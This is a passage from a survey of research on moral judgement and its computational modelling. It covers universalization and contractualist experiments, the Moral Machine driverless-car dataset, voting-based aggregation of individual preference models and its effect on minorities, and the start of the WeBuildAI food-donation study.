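Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, looked for cases in which universalization gives a different answer from rules and outcomes. They used what they call threshold problems, where an act harms nobody if a few people do it but everyone if many do. In their main story, twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a new hook goes on sale that would let each of them catch many more fish. The lake can sustain the extra fishing if fewer than three people use the hook, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John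 wants to use the hook and knows that none of the others will.

John's hook would harm nobody, and the town has no rule against it. Using it can still be wrong under universalization, depending on how many people would use the hook if they felt free to. The test is what would happen if everyone felt free to act, rather than if everyone actually did the same. Otherwise it would be wrong to become a dentist, because a society of only dentists would collapse. Even when everyone feels free to become a dentist, most people don't.

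Among participants who read that none of the other holidaymakers wanted the hook, because they had enough fish and liked a leisurely pace, 76% judged John's act acceptable. Among those who read that all nineteen wanted it but had decided against it to protect the fish, 44% did. Stories about mushrooms, birds, rabbits and clams gave similar results.

Nineteen people refusing to use a hook might look like a social norm, so a further experiment kept the refusals constant. All the neighbours wanted the hook but refused it out of loyalty to traditional fishing, without knowing it could do harm. Participants accepted John's act 93% of the time if the lake had no threshold and 51% if it had one.

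Another version tested whose welfare people considered. In it, John runs a tour boat, and a new motor oil would raise his profits however many others used it, but would kill the fish if too many did. Acceptance of John using the oil was 71% when the fishermen had no interest in it and 42% when they all wanted it. In a separate group, 88% thought John would be no worse off if everyone used the oil, so concern for him can't explain the drop. In games, by contrast, a player with Kantian concern considers their own payoff if everyone acted alike.

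### Working the model on one lake

Levine and colleagues wrote universalization as a comparison between two imagined worlds:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau\,(U(0)-U(n))+\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of people who would use the hook if they felt free to, and $U(n)$ is how well things go for everyone if they all do. The parameter $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference between the worlds affects the judgement. If $\beta$ is negative, people lean towards "acceptable" when the two worlds are equally good. The curve is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model.

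Suppose that $U$ is 0 with up to four users, falls steadily after that, and stays at −1 from seven users on. Let $\tau$ be 3 and $\beta$ be −1, which are illustrative values. If two people want the hook, $U(0)-U(2)$ is 0 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.73. If thirteen want it, $U(0)-U(13)$ is 1 and the probability is $1/(1+e^{2})$, or 0.12.

Two rival models use the same curve. An outcome-based model compares nobody using the hook with John alone using it. A "pessimistic" model assumes that everyone who wants the hook will end up using it, and calculates how much worse John would make things.

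| People who want the hook | Universalization | Outcome of John's act | Pessimistic outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

In the last row, the pessimist excuses John because the fish are already doomed. Universalization also predicts that the effect of a given level of interest depends on how many users the lake can support. With eight people interested, the probability is 0.12 here but would be 0.73 in a lake that could support ten users.

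In the experiment that tested this, each participant judged John's act at six levels of interest, from 0 to 19, in one of two lakes. One lake would collapse at seven users and the other at thirteen. Of 700 recruits, 350 passed the control questions. Acceptance fell fastest where interest crossed the lake's collapse threshold, as the model predicts. But 55% of participants accepted the act at every level, 18% rejected it at every level, and only 27% changed their answer.

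Levine and colleagues fitted the formula to that 27%, with a single $\tau$ and $\beta$ for both lakes. They fitted it once with an idealized $U$ like the one above and once with other participants' ratings of how things would go. The ratings gave the better fit, with an Akaike information criterion of 609 against 621. Lower is better, and the criterion's penalty for extra parameters was equal because both versions had the same two. However, the comparison covers only two versions of universalization and uses people selected because their answers varied, so a model that predicts the same answer at every level was bound to fail on them. The result is good evidence that universalization describes a minority of the sample, but most of the sample needs another explanation.

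The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought that people reason this way only as adults, and usually only after philosophical training. To test this, the researchers told children aged 4 to 11 about a boy who wants to take a rock from a path for his collection. Fewer children said he could take it when all the other children in the story wanted rocks too, even though none of them would take one. The effect was small. Of the 180 children who heard two stories, one with high interest in the rocks and one with low interest, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed in the predicted direction and 11 changed in the opposite direction.

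### Painting the neighbour's house

Universalization can produce a rule where none exists. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *When rules are over-ruled*, studied when people may break a rule they already accept. In their scenario, a wealthy stranger offers Hank money to do something to his neighbour's property without asking. The requests range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house, and the offers range from $100 to $1 million. In one version, the stranger threatens the life of Hank's son instead. Each of 360 online participants judged ten requests at a single offer. Another 100 participants stated the least money an owner would accept for each kind of damage.

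If Hank and his neighbour could talk, the neighbour would presumably agree whenever the stranger's money was enough to compensate him. Acceptance should therefore rise with the offer and fall with the compensation an owner would demand. With $p$ as the share of participants who accept a deal, the fitted regression was

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c + 0.136\,\log(\text{offer}) - 0.212\,\log(\text{demand}).$$

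Here $c$ is a constant. For the demand, the researchers used the 90th percentile of the stated amounts, assuming that a cautious judge allows for a neighbour who values his mailbox unusually highly. Both effects were clearly different from zero. A strict rule against touching other people's property predicts neither effect, and a rule that treats more damage as a worse violation predicts only the second. The second coefficient is larger, so multiplying both amounts by ten would lower acceptance slightly. This suggests that participants cared about the damage itself as well as whether the money would cover it.

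Both amounts would also influence someone who maximizes total welfare or cares somewhat about the neighbour. Levine and colleagues therefore asked how much of the money Hank owes his neighbour. Suppose the stranger pays $1,000 and the neighbour would want $200 for the damage. If Hank cares about his neighbour's losses, he might pay up to $200. If he wants the greatest total welfare and they are about equally rich, he should hand over half, or $500, because an extra dollar does more good for whoever has less. A negotiation could end at either figure, since the neighbour might settle for his losses or insist on half. The bargaining model therefore predicts that answers will cluster around $200 and $500.

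The researchers point out that a mixture of the two rival models predicts the same clusters. Le Pargneux describes later experiments with this dilemma that distinguish between these explanations. Participants were more willing to accept the deal when they read that the neighbour was a reasonable person who would probably agree. They also thought it better for Hank to pay the neighbour than to give the money to charity or to another victim of similar damage. A bargain with the neighbour gives a reason to favour him in particular that welfare maximization does not.

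As with the hook, many participants did not follow the model. About 60% rejected every deal they saw, as the strict rule predicts.

### Jumping the queue

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested a more familiar rule, that people should wait their turn in a queue. They recruited 407 people and kept 301 after an attention check. Each participant considered a queue at a deli, an airport or a bathroom, and judged whether various people could go ahead without waiting. The 25 cases included a customer who had dropped his soup spoon, a diabetic who urgently needed sugar and a traveller whose flight left in three hours.

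Participants also rated how much better or worse off queue-jumping would leave the first, middle and last person in line, everyone in line combined, and the person who cut in. They then rated how well things would go if everyone in the same situation cut in. Of all these ratings, this universalization rating correlated most strongly with the verdicts. The benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable influence. A simple exception to the rule, such as letting people through if they don't want the main service, could not explain the results, because acceptance varied by degrees from case to case.

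This is weaker evidence for universalization than the fishing experiments, which varied the number of interested people and measured the effect. Here, participants who already thought it fine to ask for a spoon might therefore have rated it harmless for everyone to ask. The order of the ratings and verdicts made no detectable difference, but that doesn't show which caused the other.

Awad and colleagues represented the judgements as a network with three layers: the facts of the situation, a person's evaluations of it, and the verdict. They adapted it from the CP-net, a diagram of conditional preferences such as "red wine rather than white if there is meat". A fact can affect the verdict directly, as when someone rejects all queue-jumping at airports without estimating the delay, or indirectly, through the evaluations. They identify the direct route with fast thinking and the indirect one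 with slow thinking. Their version of the dual-process account keeps this distinction, but slow thinking can involve questions about agreement as well as sums of consequences. They chose the links in the network by significance tests, which test whether variables are related but don't measure how well the whole network would predict a new case.

### When it pays to simulate an agreement

*Resource rational contractualism* proposes a reason why one mind would use all these procedures. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would meet and negotiate, but this usually takes too much time and effort. People therefore approximate the result by imagining the negotiation, universalizing, adding up harms and benefits, or following a rule that has worked before. On this view, rules and consequences are both shortcuts to an agreement, whereas in the dual-process account they compete.

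Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems should choose between shortcuts in the same way. In their formula, an agent picks the method $m$ that maximizes

$$E\left[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m,x_m)\right].$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method produces, $\Delta u_i$ is what person $i$ gains from it compared with no cooperation, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. The product of everyone's gains is called the Nash product. The formula takes the expected value $E$ because the agent is unsure what others want.

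Suppose applying a rule gives two people gains whose product is 6 and takes 1 unit of effort, while simulating bargaining gives a product of 9 and takes 5 units. Subtracting the effort leaves 5 for the rule and 4 for bargaining, so the rule is the better choice. If the stakes double for each person, the products quadruple to 24 and 36, and bargaining is better by 31 to 23. Bargaining is also better at the original stakes if the situation is so new that the old rule yields a product of only 3. However, measuring everyone's gains in units half the size would also quadruple the products, and could change the choice of method when nothing in the situation had changed. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand how the effort of thinking compares with the gains.

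In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on people. As Le Pargneux reports, they varied the stakes in the dilemma about the neighbour and fitted a model in which people use virtual bargaining when the stakes are high and follow the rule when they are low. About a third of participants switched between the two, another third always used virtual bargaining, and the rest always followed the rule.

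In *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism*, Kardos doubts that computing capacity alone determines which process people use, partly because decisions that involve no simulation have a persistent influence. The behavior of the two-thirds of participants who never switched could be consistent with this doubt. They could also have found one method so easy, or the other so demanding, that the stakes in the experiment made no difference.

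### Why one set of weights may not be enough

These results are a problem for models that fit a single set of feature weights to everyone's moral judgements. In the lake experiment, 55% of participants always accepted John's act and 27% varied. If everyone in the second group had switched from yes to no at the threshold, overall acceptance would have fallen from 82% to 55%. A pooled model would then imply that everyone gives the threshold a little weight, when most people ignore it and some treat it as decisive.

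Fitting a separate model to each person would solve this, but it would not help with people who change procedures. Suppose someone would accept a deal with probability 0.05 when following a rule and 0.90 after imagining a negotiation. If she imagines a negotiation 20% of the time when little is at stake and 80% of the time when much is at stake, her overall probability of accepting rises from 0.22 to 0.73. A weighted sum fitted to the low-stakes cases would underestimate how likely she is to accept in the high-stakes ones. The modeller could add a term for the stakes or model the choice of procedure directly. Modelling the choice takes more data from each person but might carry over better to a new domain.

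The list of features may also have to include facts that are not about the act. John uses the same hook, does the same harm and breaks no rule in both versions of the first fishing story, but the versions differ in how many other people would like to do the same. In Hank's case, the relevant fact is what his neighbour would say if asked.

*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme, 2026) models an imagined negotiation with structured argumentation instead of weighted sums. In this branch of logic, arguments attack and defend one another. Each argument gives one person's reason for or against an action, based on a value such as privacy or well-being. The program drops reasons too slight for that person to raise, then checks whether any remaining reason outweighs those on the other side. It never adds reasons together, so if a home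 assistant could spare five people a small inconvenience by revealing a sixth person's medical history, the five reasons would count for no more than the strongest of them. This follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if it can be justified by principles that no individual could reasonably reject. The paper illustrates the framework with a household example. Whether people's own judgements also ignore how many people are affected is a separate question.

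### Rival explanations

A critic can reply that richer rules or outcomes would fit the same data. The rival models in the fishing study are very simple, and they omit a plausible rule against profiting from other people's restraint while refusing to share it. When nineteen people want the hook, John can use it safely only because they hold back, but he does not depend on anyone's restraint when nobody else wants it or the lake has no threshold. Such a rule predicts nearly the same pattern as universalization. Some participants may have had it in mind, because 56% of responses endorsed unfairness as an explanation of why John's act was wrong, compared with 86% for the outcome if everyone did the same. The experiments with a reasonable neighbour are harder to explain with rules or outcomes, since they change only what he would probably agree to. A rule with an exception for likely consent would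 fit those as well, but it would be difficult to distinguish from imagined agreement.

Universalization also has some hidden flexibility, because its result can depend on how the act is described. Levine and colleagues ask whether John's act should stand for "everybody may use the hook" or for "everybody named John may use the hook". The second could be universalized without harm. This resembles Salonia's objection that predictions about Kantian players depend on what the actions are called. The experimenters avoided the problem by telling participants exactly who wanted to do what, but someone modelling a real dispute would have to choose the description.

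Another worry is the narrow range of evidence. The hook and the neighbour are constructed cases, and most participants were online survey workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The neighbour study used strange cases so that participants could not repeat a verdict they had learned elsewhere, and its claim about what is acceptable is limited to the participants' culture. Other work has widened the range of tasks. Le Pargneux, Chater and Zeitoun studied contractualist judgement in five preregistered online experiments with 3,636 people. Le Pargneux also describes a game with real rewards in which players could destroy someone else's lottery ticket to release extra tickets. Most thought it best to destroy the ticket and share the extra ones with its owner, rather than leave it alone or give more valuable tickets to a third person.

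He and Fiery Cushman developed twelve further scenarios in which two people could both benefit if either did something unpleasant, such as travelling to a client's office. One of them had more bargaining power because they had less to lose without a deal. Participants' moral judgements systematically favoured the more powerful person. A model of hypothetical agreement may therefore predict judgements well partly because it reproduces an advantage that many people would, on reflection, call unfair.

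Even a model that fit people's judgements perfectly would not show that they imagine a negotiation. Le Pargneux distinguishes full virtual bargaining, in which people imagine offers and counter-offers, from a minimal kind in which they go straight to a mutually beneficial result such as an even split. The experiments support the minimal kind, and he considers it unclear how far the full kind is involved. The fishing data are similarly ambiguous, because participants might have asked which rule would be best for everyone or which rule everyone would accept. Either way, they would condemn using the hook when too many people want it. The answers could differ for a rule that brings a large total benefit at the expense of one person, who would have every reason to refuse it. A modeller would need cases of that kind to find out which question people are answering.

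## The Moral Machine: letting models of survey respondents vote on driverless-car dilemmas

The Moral Machine collected judgements on a far larger scale than the experiments on fishing hooks and queues, which asked hundreds of people about a few carefully built cases. The website, launched in June 2016, shows visitors a driverless car whose brakes have failed and asks which of two groups should die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Other researchers have used these answers to model individual visitors, and some have proposed letting the models vote on what a car should do.

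### The dilemmas and the answers

Visitors answered 13 dilemmas per session. In each one, the car either stayed on course or swerved, killing one group of one to five characters and sparing another. There were 20 characters, including a pregnant woman, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. One dilemma per session was entirely random. The other twelve compared groups that differed by sex, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two dilemmas for each. The program also randomized which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. With these nine factors, there were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

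For each factor, Awad and colleagues computed an average marginal component effect. This is the probability that respondents spare characters with an attribute, minus the probability that they spare characters with the opposite attribute, averaged over everything else that varies. For age it was 0.49 in favour of the young. Since a dilemma between young and old must spare one or the other, this means that respondents spared the young about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Preferences for women, athletes and executives were weaker but clear, and respondents cared little whether the car stayed on course.

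These averages don't show how anyone reached their answers. One visitor may have weighed all nine factors while another followed the rule "always go straight on", and both count equally.

About 493,000 visitors also filled in a questionnaire. Their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion each shifted the preferences by less than 0.1, and none reversed a preference. Preferences varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their nine averages. This produced a Western cluster, an Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern cluster made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern, which also had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Respondents in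 countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers, and those in more unequal countries distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status.

The project's website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest scores 0 and the country where it is strongest scores 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists the scores of four countries:

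| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| The young | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

Japan's 0.00 means that Japanese respondents had the weakest preference for saving more people among the 117 countries ranked, not that they had no preference.

### Fitting a model to each voter

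While Awad and colleagues studied how people judge driverless-car dilemmas, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) proposes a four-step procedure that a car could use to decide them: collect comparisons from many voters, fit a model to each voter, merge the models into one, and apply a voting rule to the merged model when a dilemma arises.

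The first step used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors, about 14 each. Each outcome has 23 features, including the count of each character, the total number of characters, and whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians.

To each voter they fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. The voter's utility for an outcome $x$ is a random draw from a bell curve centred on $\beta \cdot x$, the sum of the outcome's features multiplied by the voter's weights $\beta$. The voter picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw, so

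$$P(x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x - z)\big).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one.

Fourteen answers are very few for estimating 23 weights, so many different sets of weights will usually reproduce all of a voter's answers but predict different choices in the next dilemma.

The third step combines the voters' models into one, because a car has a split second to act and cannot run 1.3 million models in that time. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted the model whose predicted rankings were closest to the average of all the voters' rankings, but they found no straightforward way to compute it. They averaged the voters' weights instead, and proved that this gives the model whose utilities are closest to the voters' average utilities.

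Averaging weights can give a different answer from letting the models vote. Suppose two voters' models each score option B 1 point higher than option A, and a third voter's model scores A 2.5 points higher than B. The first two voters would each choose B with probability 0.84 and the third with probability 0.006, so average support for B is 56%. But averaging the weights puts A ahead by about 0.17 points. The 2.5-point gap shows that the third voter would choose A very reliably, but it doesn't show that A matters more to them. Averaging therefore gives people who apply a simple rule without exception more influence than people who waver.

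### Why the choice of voting rule stops mattering

The merged model assigns a probability to every possible ranking of any set of options, and Noothigattu and colleagues treat this as the share of voters who hold that ranking. A voting rule then has to pick a winner. If the car has ten possible manoeuvres, voters could rank them in 3,628,800 ways. Standard rules can also pick different winners from the same rankings, as the Borda count and a majority vote did for the five judges choosing a kidney patient.

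Swap-dominance solves both problems. Option A swap-dominates option B if every ranking with A above B has at least as many supporters as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In this example with 100 voters, A swap-dominates B:

| Ranking with A above B | Voters | A and B exchanged | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | B, A, C | 20 |
| A, C, B | 20 | B, C, A | 10 |
| C, A, B | 12 | C, B, A | 8 |

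Suppose a rule treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for rising in someone's ranking, but elects B here and not A. If the surplus voters in each row (10, 10 and 4 of them) swap A and B in their rankings, B moves up and A moves down, so B must still win and A must still lose. But the same number of voters hold each ranking as at the start, except with the names A and B swapped, so a rule that treats voters and options alike must now elect A and not B. This is a contradiction, so the rule cannot elect B without also electing A.

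In a Thurstone–Mosteller model, the option with the higher average utility always swap-dominates the other. The bell curves all have the same width, so the higher of two draws is more likely to come from the curve with the higher centre. The option with the highest average utility therefore wins, or at least ties, under the Borda count, a simple count of first places and most other common rules. This means the car only has to compute one weighted sum for each manoeuvre and choose the manoeuvre with the largest.

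The last step therefore takes very little computation, but the theorem does not establish which voting rule is best for the original voters. Rules disagree most when a population has distinct camps, like the groups of three and two judges in the kidney example. A single Thurstone–Mosteller model cannot represent camps, because it has only one set of weights, with everyone scattered around it. The contested choice is the earlier one to average the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest that a mixture of several models might be more accurate, but they point out that their theory would no longer apply and that someone would have to decide how to combine the models.

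### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.2% when the car has two options, falling to 95.1% when it has ten. Accuracy here means how often the merged model's choice matches the winner of a Borda count over rankings sampled from the individual voters' models, across 3,000 test cases. The results show that merging the models loses little, but they do not measure how well the system predicts human answers, because accuracy could be just as high if the models described the voters incorrectly.

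To test the individual models, the researchers simulated voters whose true weights they knew. With ten features, five options and 30 comparisons per voter, the fitted models gave the same winner as the true weights 84.3% of the time, rising to 92.4% with 100 comparisons. With 20 features and 30 comparisons, the figure was only 74.6%, and the real data have even more features and about half as many comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 comparisons may be too few for truly accurate models of individuals, but they expect much of the noise to cancel when the system combines the models.

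### Learning about one person from the others

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) presents a model that learns more from few answers, partly by using fewer weights. The model has values for 18 abstract features, such as "female", "old" and "doctor", rather than a separate value for each character. A female doctor's value is the sum of the values for "female" and "doctor", so an answer about one character also gives information about others who share a feature. The probability of swerving then follows the Bradley–Terry formula.

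Their other change was to make the model hierarchical. Each person's weights $w_i$ vary around the average weights $w^g$ of a group, such as a country:

$$w_i \sim \text{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how much the weight on each feature varies across people in the group and which weights are correlated. If people who value babies highly also tend to value pregnant women highly, an answer about a baby is evidence about both weights. The program estimates each person's weights, the group average and the matrix together by Bayesian inference, which combines prior assumptions with the answers.

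A simplified example with one weight shows the effect. Suppose the group's average weight on sparing children is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5 between people. One respondent's eight answers, taken alone, give an estimate of 0 with a standard error of 1. The model averages the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The precision is 4 for the group and 1 for the respondent's answers, so the combined estimate is $(4\times1+1\times0)/5$, or 0.8. If the respondent had given 80 answers that also yielded an estimate of 0, their precision would be about 10 and the combined estimate would fall to 0.29. The more answers a person gives, the less the estimate depends on the group average.

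Kim and colleagues tested this on samples of 4 to 128 people who had completed a session. They fitted the models to each person's first eight answers and predicted the remaining five. The hierarchical model did better than both a model with one set of weights for everyone and a separate model for each person. It improved steadily as the sample grew, while the separate models did not improve because each used only one person's answers.

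They also checked the model against response times, which it had not been fitted to. In 22,451 judgements by 1,727 Americans, people took longer over the dilemmas in which the model gave both outcomes a similar probability. This supports the idea that the fitted values track how hard a choice is, although many other models would also predict slower responses to difficult dilemmas.

The hierarchy makes estimates less accurate for unusual people. In the example, someone who values children and adults equally gets a weight of 0.8 after eight answers. The resulting prediction errors are small on average, but they all shift a dissenter's predicted answers towards the group's. If such models were used to vote, part of the dissenter's vote would go to the prevailing view. Kim and colleagues did not combine their models into a decision, and they described the system of Noothigattu and colleagues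 as a natural complement to their work.

### A neural network trained on the same answers

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) replaced the weighted sum with a small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. They trained it on existing answers from visitors who had filled in the questionnaire. Its input is the number of each character on each side, and it can learn that a character's value depends on who else is present. It predicted 77% of the answers on 1.7 million dilemmas held back from training.

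To see what the network had learned, Goel and colleagues generated 20,000 artificial dilemmas and measured how much a character's presence on one side changed the network's probability of sparing that side, after adjusting for group size. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 0.12 and a baby's pushchair by 0.11. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06, a cat by 0.05 and a homeless person by 0.04.

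The 77% accuracy is evidence that the network can predict the more common answer. It is weaker evidence for Goel and colleagues' conclusion that "moral competence" doesn't need a large model. The network isn't told who is answering, so if people split 77 to 23 on every dilemma, no such model could do better than 77%. Larger versions of the network reached only 77.5%, which is what one would expect if disagreement between people limited accuracy more than the network's size did. Nobody has shown how much of the remaining error comes from disagreement and how much from people's own inconsistency.

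### Self-selected visitors and artificial cases

People who play a moral game online are not a random sample of any country, and a large number of players doesn't correct that bias. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* cites a broader warning against using unqualified big data to hype results. Awad and colleagues reply that their clusters match cultural groupings established by earlier research, and that the answers vary with national wealth and institutions in plausible ways that random clicking would not produce. The small effects of age, income and politics also suggest that adjusting for them would change little. But people who seek out such a website may still differ from people who don't. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the results as settling the matter, and they hope governments will organize more inclusive consultations.

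The dilemmas are artificial because they specify with certainty who everyone is and who will die. A real car might calculate that staying on course has a 30% chance of killing three people (0.9 expected deaths), while swerving will certainly kill one. A modeller can multiply each weight by a probability, but the website's answers don't show whether people judge risks that way.

Visitors also judge the dilemmas as onlookers. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* reports experiments in which people who took the pedestrian's point of view were the most willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those who took the passenger's were the least willing. As the number of pedestrians rose, more people in every group favoured sacrificing the passenger, but the groups usually still differed.

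Awad and colleagues defend the simplifications as necessary to keep the project manageable, and varying the scenarios at random does let researchers separate nine factors that real accidents would mix together. One alternative is to study ordinary driving. *Goodness behind a wheel* uses realistic traffic simulations and describes a "hybrid" approach that combines lay intuitions with expert judgement. This gives up some of the Moral Machine's scale in exchange for cases closer to those a car will encounter.

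### How much influence a minority keeps

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how averaging weights affects a minority. They imagined a population of two groups, in which everyone in a group has the same weights, and looked only at cases where the groups would choose differently. A minority of 30% gets its way in fewer than 30% of these cases.

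Each group's weights form an arrow, and both arrows have the same length. If the angle between them is $\theta$ degrees and the cases are spread evenly in all directions, the groups disagree about a fraction $\theta/180$ of them. The average of the two arrows lies at some smaller angle $\varphi$ from the majority's, and the minority prevails in a fraction $\varphi/\theta$ of the disputes. For a 30% minority,

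$$\tan\varphi = \frac{0.3\sin\theta}{0.7+0.3\cos\theta}.$$

| Share of all cases in dispute | Disputes in which the 30% minority prevails |
|---|---|
| One third | 28% |
| One half | 26% |
| Two thirds | 21% |
| Five sixths | 13% |

The minority loses most when it strongly disagrees with the majority, because an arrow pointing in nearly the opposite direction mainly shortens the majority's arrow and hardly turns it.

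These figures assume honest answers. Feffer and colleagues prove that if each group can misreport its weights, the majority can always find a report that brings the average exactly into line with its true weights, whatever the minority reports. If the groups reach an equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups hold nearly opposite views and are similar in size, an equilibrium may not exist.

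Real groups are not uniform, and people who answer 13 dilemmas on a website cannot state their weights directly. Feffer and colleagues say they assumed uniform groups to make the problem visible, and they argue that variation within groups would not remove it. A better defence of averaging is that the obvious alternative, a majority vote on each case, treats minorities worse, because the 30% would win no disputes. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to misreport in the two-group model, but it also lets the majority win every dispute.

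A random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows their preferences, does give the minority 30% and gives nobody a reason to lie about their preferences. Critics think it leaves too much to chance for life-and-death decisions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single model whose choices are partly random can give everyone the same expected welfare as this lottery, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. The paper also derives rules that maximize total welfare while limiting the harm to any individual or group.

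Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, instead protect minorities with a veto. In the basic version, a united 30% minority that disapproves of all ten options on a list can block the two it likes least. This could help decide in advance which kinds of driving behaviour to permit, but a Moral Machine dilemma has only two options, and a 30% minority could block neither.

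### Whether many judges are wiser than one

Even a perfectly representative and fair survey would only show what people think. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to a language model trained on moral verdicts, compares such surveys with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, which the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. The average guess was very close to the true weight. That could be checked by weighing the ox, but there is no comparable way to check whether a moral verdict is right, and the average verdict often just reflects the majority or the status quo. In parts of Europe, most people hold prejudices against Roma, and a model trained on their answers could inherit those prejudices.

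One reply is that aggregation removes individual error. Conitzer and colleagues, in a passage that Noothigattu and colleagues quote, argue that a system built from many people's moral views may be better than any one person because idiosyncratic mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate". There is a mathematical basis for this. Suppose 101 judges decide independently and each is right with probability $p$. The majority is right with probability

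$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}p^k(1-p)^{101-k}.$$

If each judge is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, that falls to about 2%. Adding judges makes the majority more accurate when each judge is right more than half the time and less accurate when each is right less than half the time.

People may be good judges overall and still share a bias about particular cases. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time in four cases out of five, but only 20% of the time in the fifth, where a common prejudice misleads them. Each judge is right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right almost every time in the first four cases and almost never in the fifth, so it is right about 80% of the time overall. But the victims of the prejudice are worse off, because one judge in five would have given them a fair verdict and the majority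 almost never does. Conitzer and colleagues correctly claimed that idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out, but their claim does not cover prejudices that many judges share.

Averaging weights has a similar effect. It cancels out personal quirks across 1.3 million voters but preserves a slight shared bias against homeless people. A car that always picks the option with the highest score would then decide every otherwise even case against the homeless person. Noothigattu and colleagues ask whether features such as sex and profession should count at all. Removing them would help, but the designers would then be overruling the voters for reasons that did not come from the vote.

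The talk of error is also hard to reconcile with Noothigattu and colleagues' reason for voting, which is that there is no agreed specification of the correct moral principles. The two are consistent if correct principles exist and people perceive them imperfectly. But then the argument depends on whether the judges are right 60% of the time or 40%, which nobody can check.

The better case for a vote is that a decision has to be made and the people who will live with it should have a say. Noothigattu and colleagues would use their system only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma has failed and the law has left the choice open. They would add ethical principles as people come to agree on them. Awad and colleagues don't ask governments to follow the survey either, but they warn that a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain why, and will face a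 backlash when a car sacrifices children. On this view, the system's legitimacy matters more than its wisdom, so it matters a great deal who votes. The Moral Machine's makers built it to study how people judge, and its visitors hadn't agreed to decide how cars should behave.

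## Food donation: giving each stakeholder's model a vote

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) gave votes to people the decisions would affect, whereas the visitors who judged crashes on the Moral Machine had no stake in the outcome. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh. When a shop or canteen has surplus food, the organization picks a food pantry, shelter or other nonprofit to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there.

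Employees called dispatchers made these choices by hand, sometimes more than 100 a day each. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the recipient organizations ended up with 70% of the donations. 412 Food Rescue wanted to spread the food more evenly. But donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so sending food where people need it most can mean longer drives for volunteers. The organization's staff were unsure how to balance recipients' needs against driving distance.

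Lee and colleagues recruited three employees, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers (counting a couple who took part together as one) and six people from donor organizations. The people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that they usually don't know where the food comes from and that 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organizations had to speak for them.

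### Two ways to build a personal model

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients while thinking aloud. Drawing on earlier interviews with stakeholders, the researchers described each recipient using eight features, including travel time, the number of clients, the local poverty rate and the weeks since the last donation. A program then fitted a weighted sum of the features to each participant's answers, using the same Thurstone–Mosteller model as the Moral Machine voting system.

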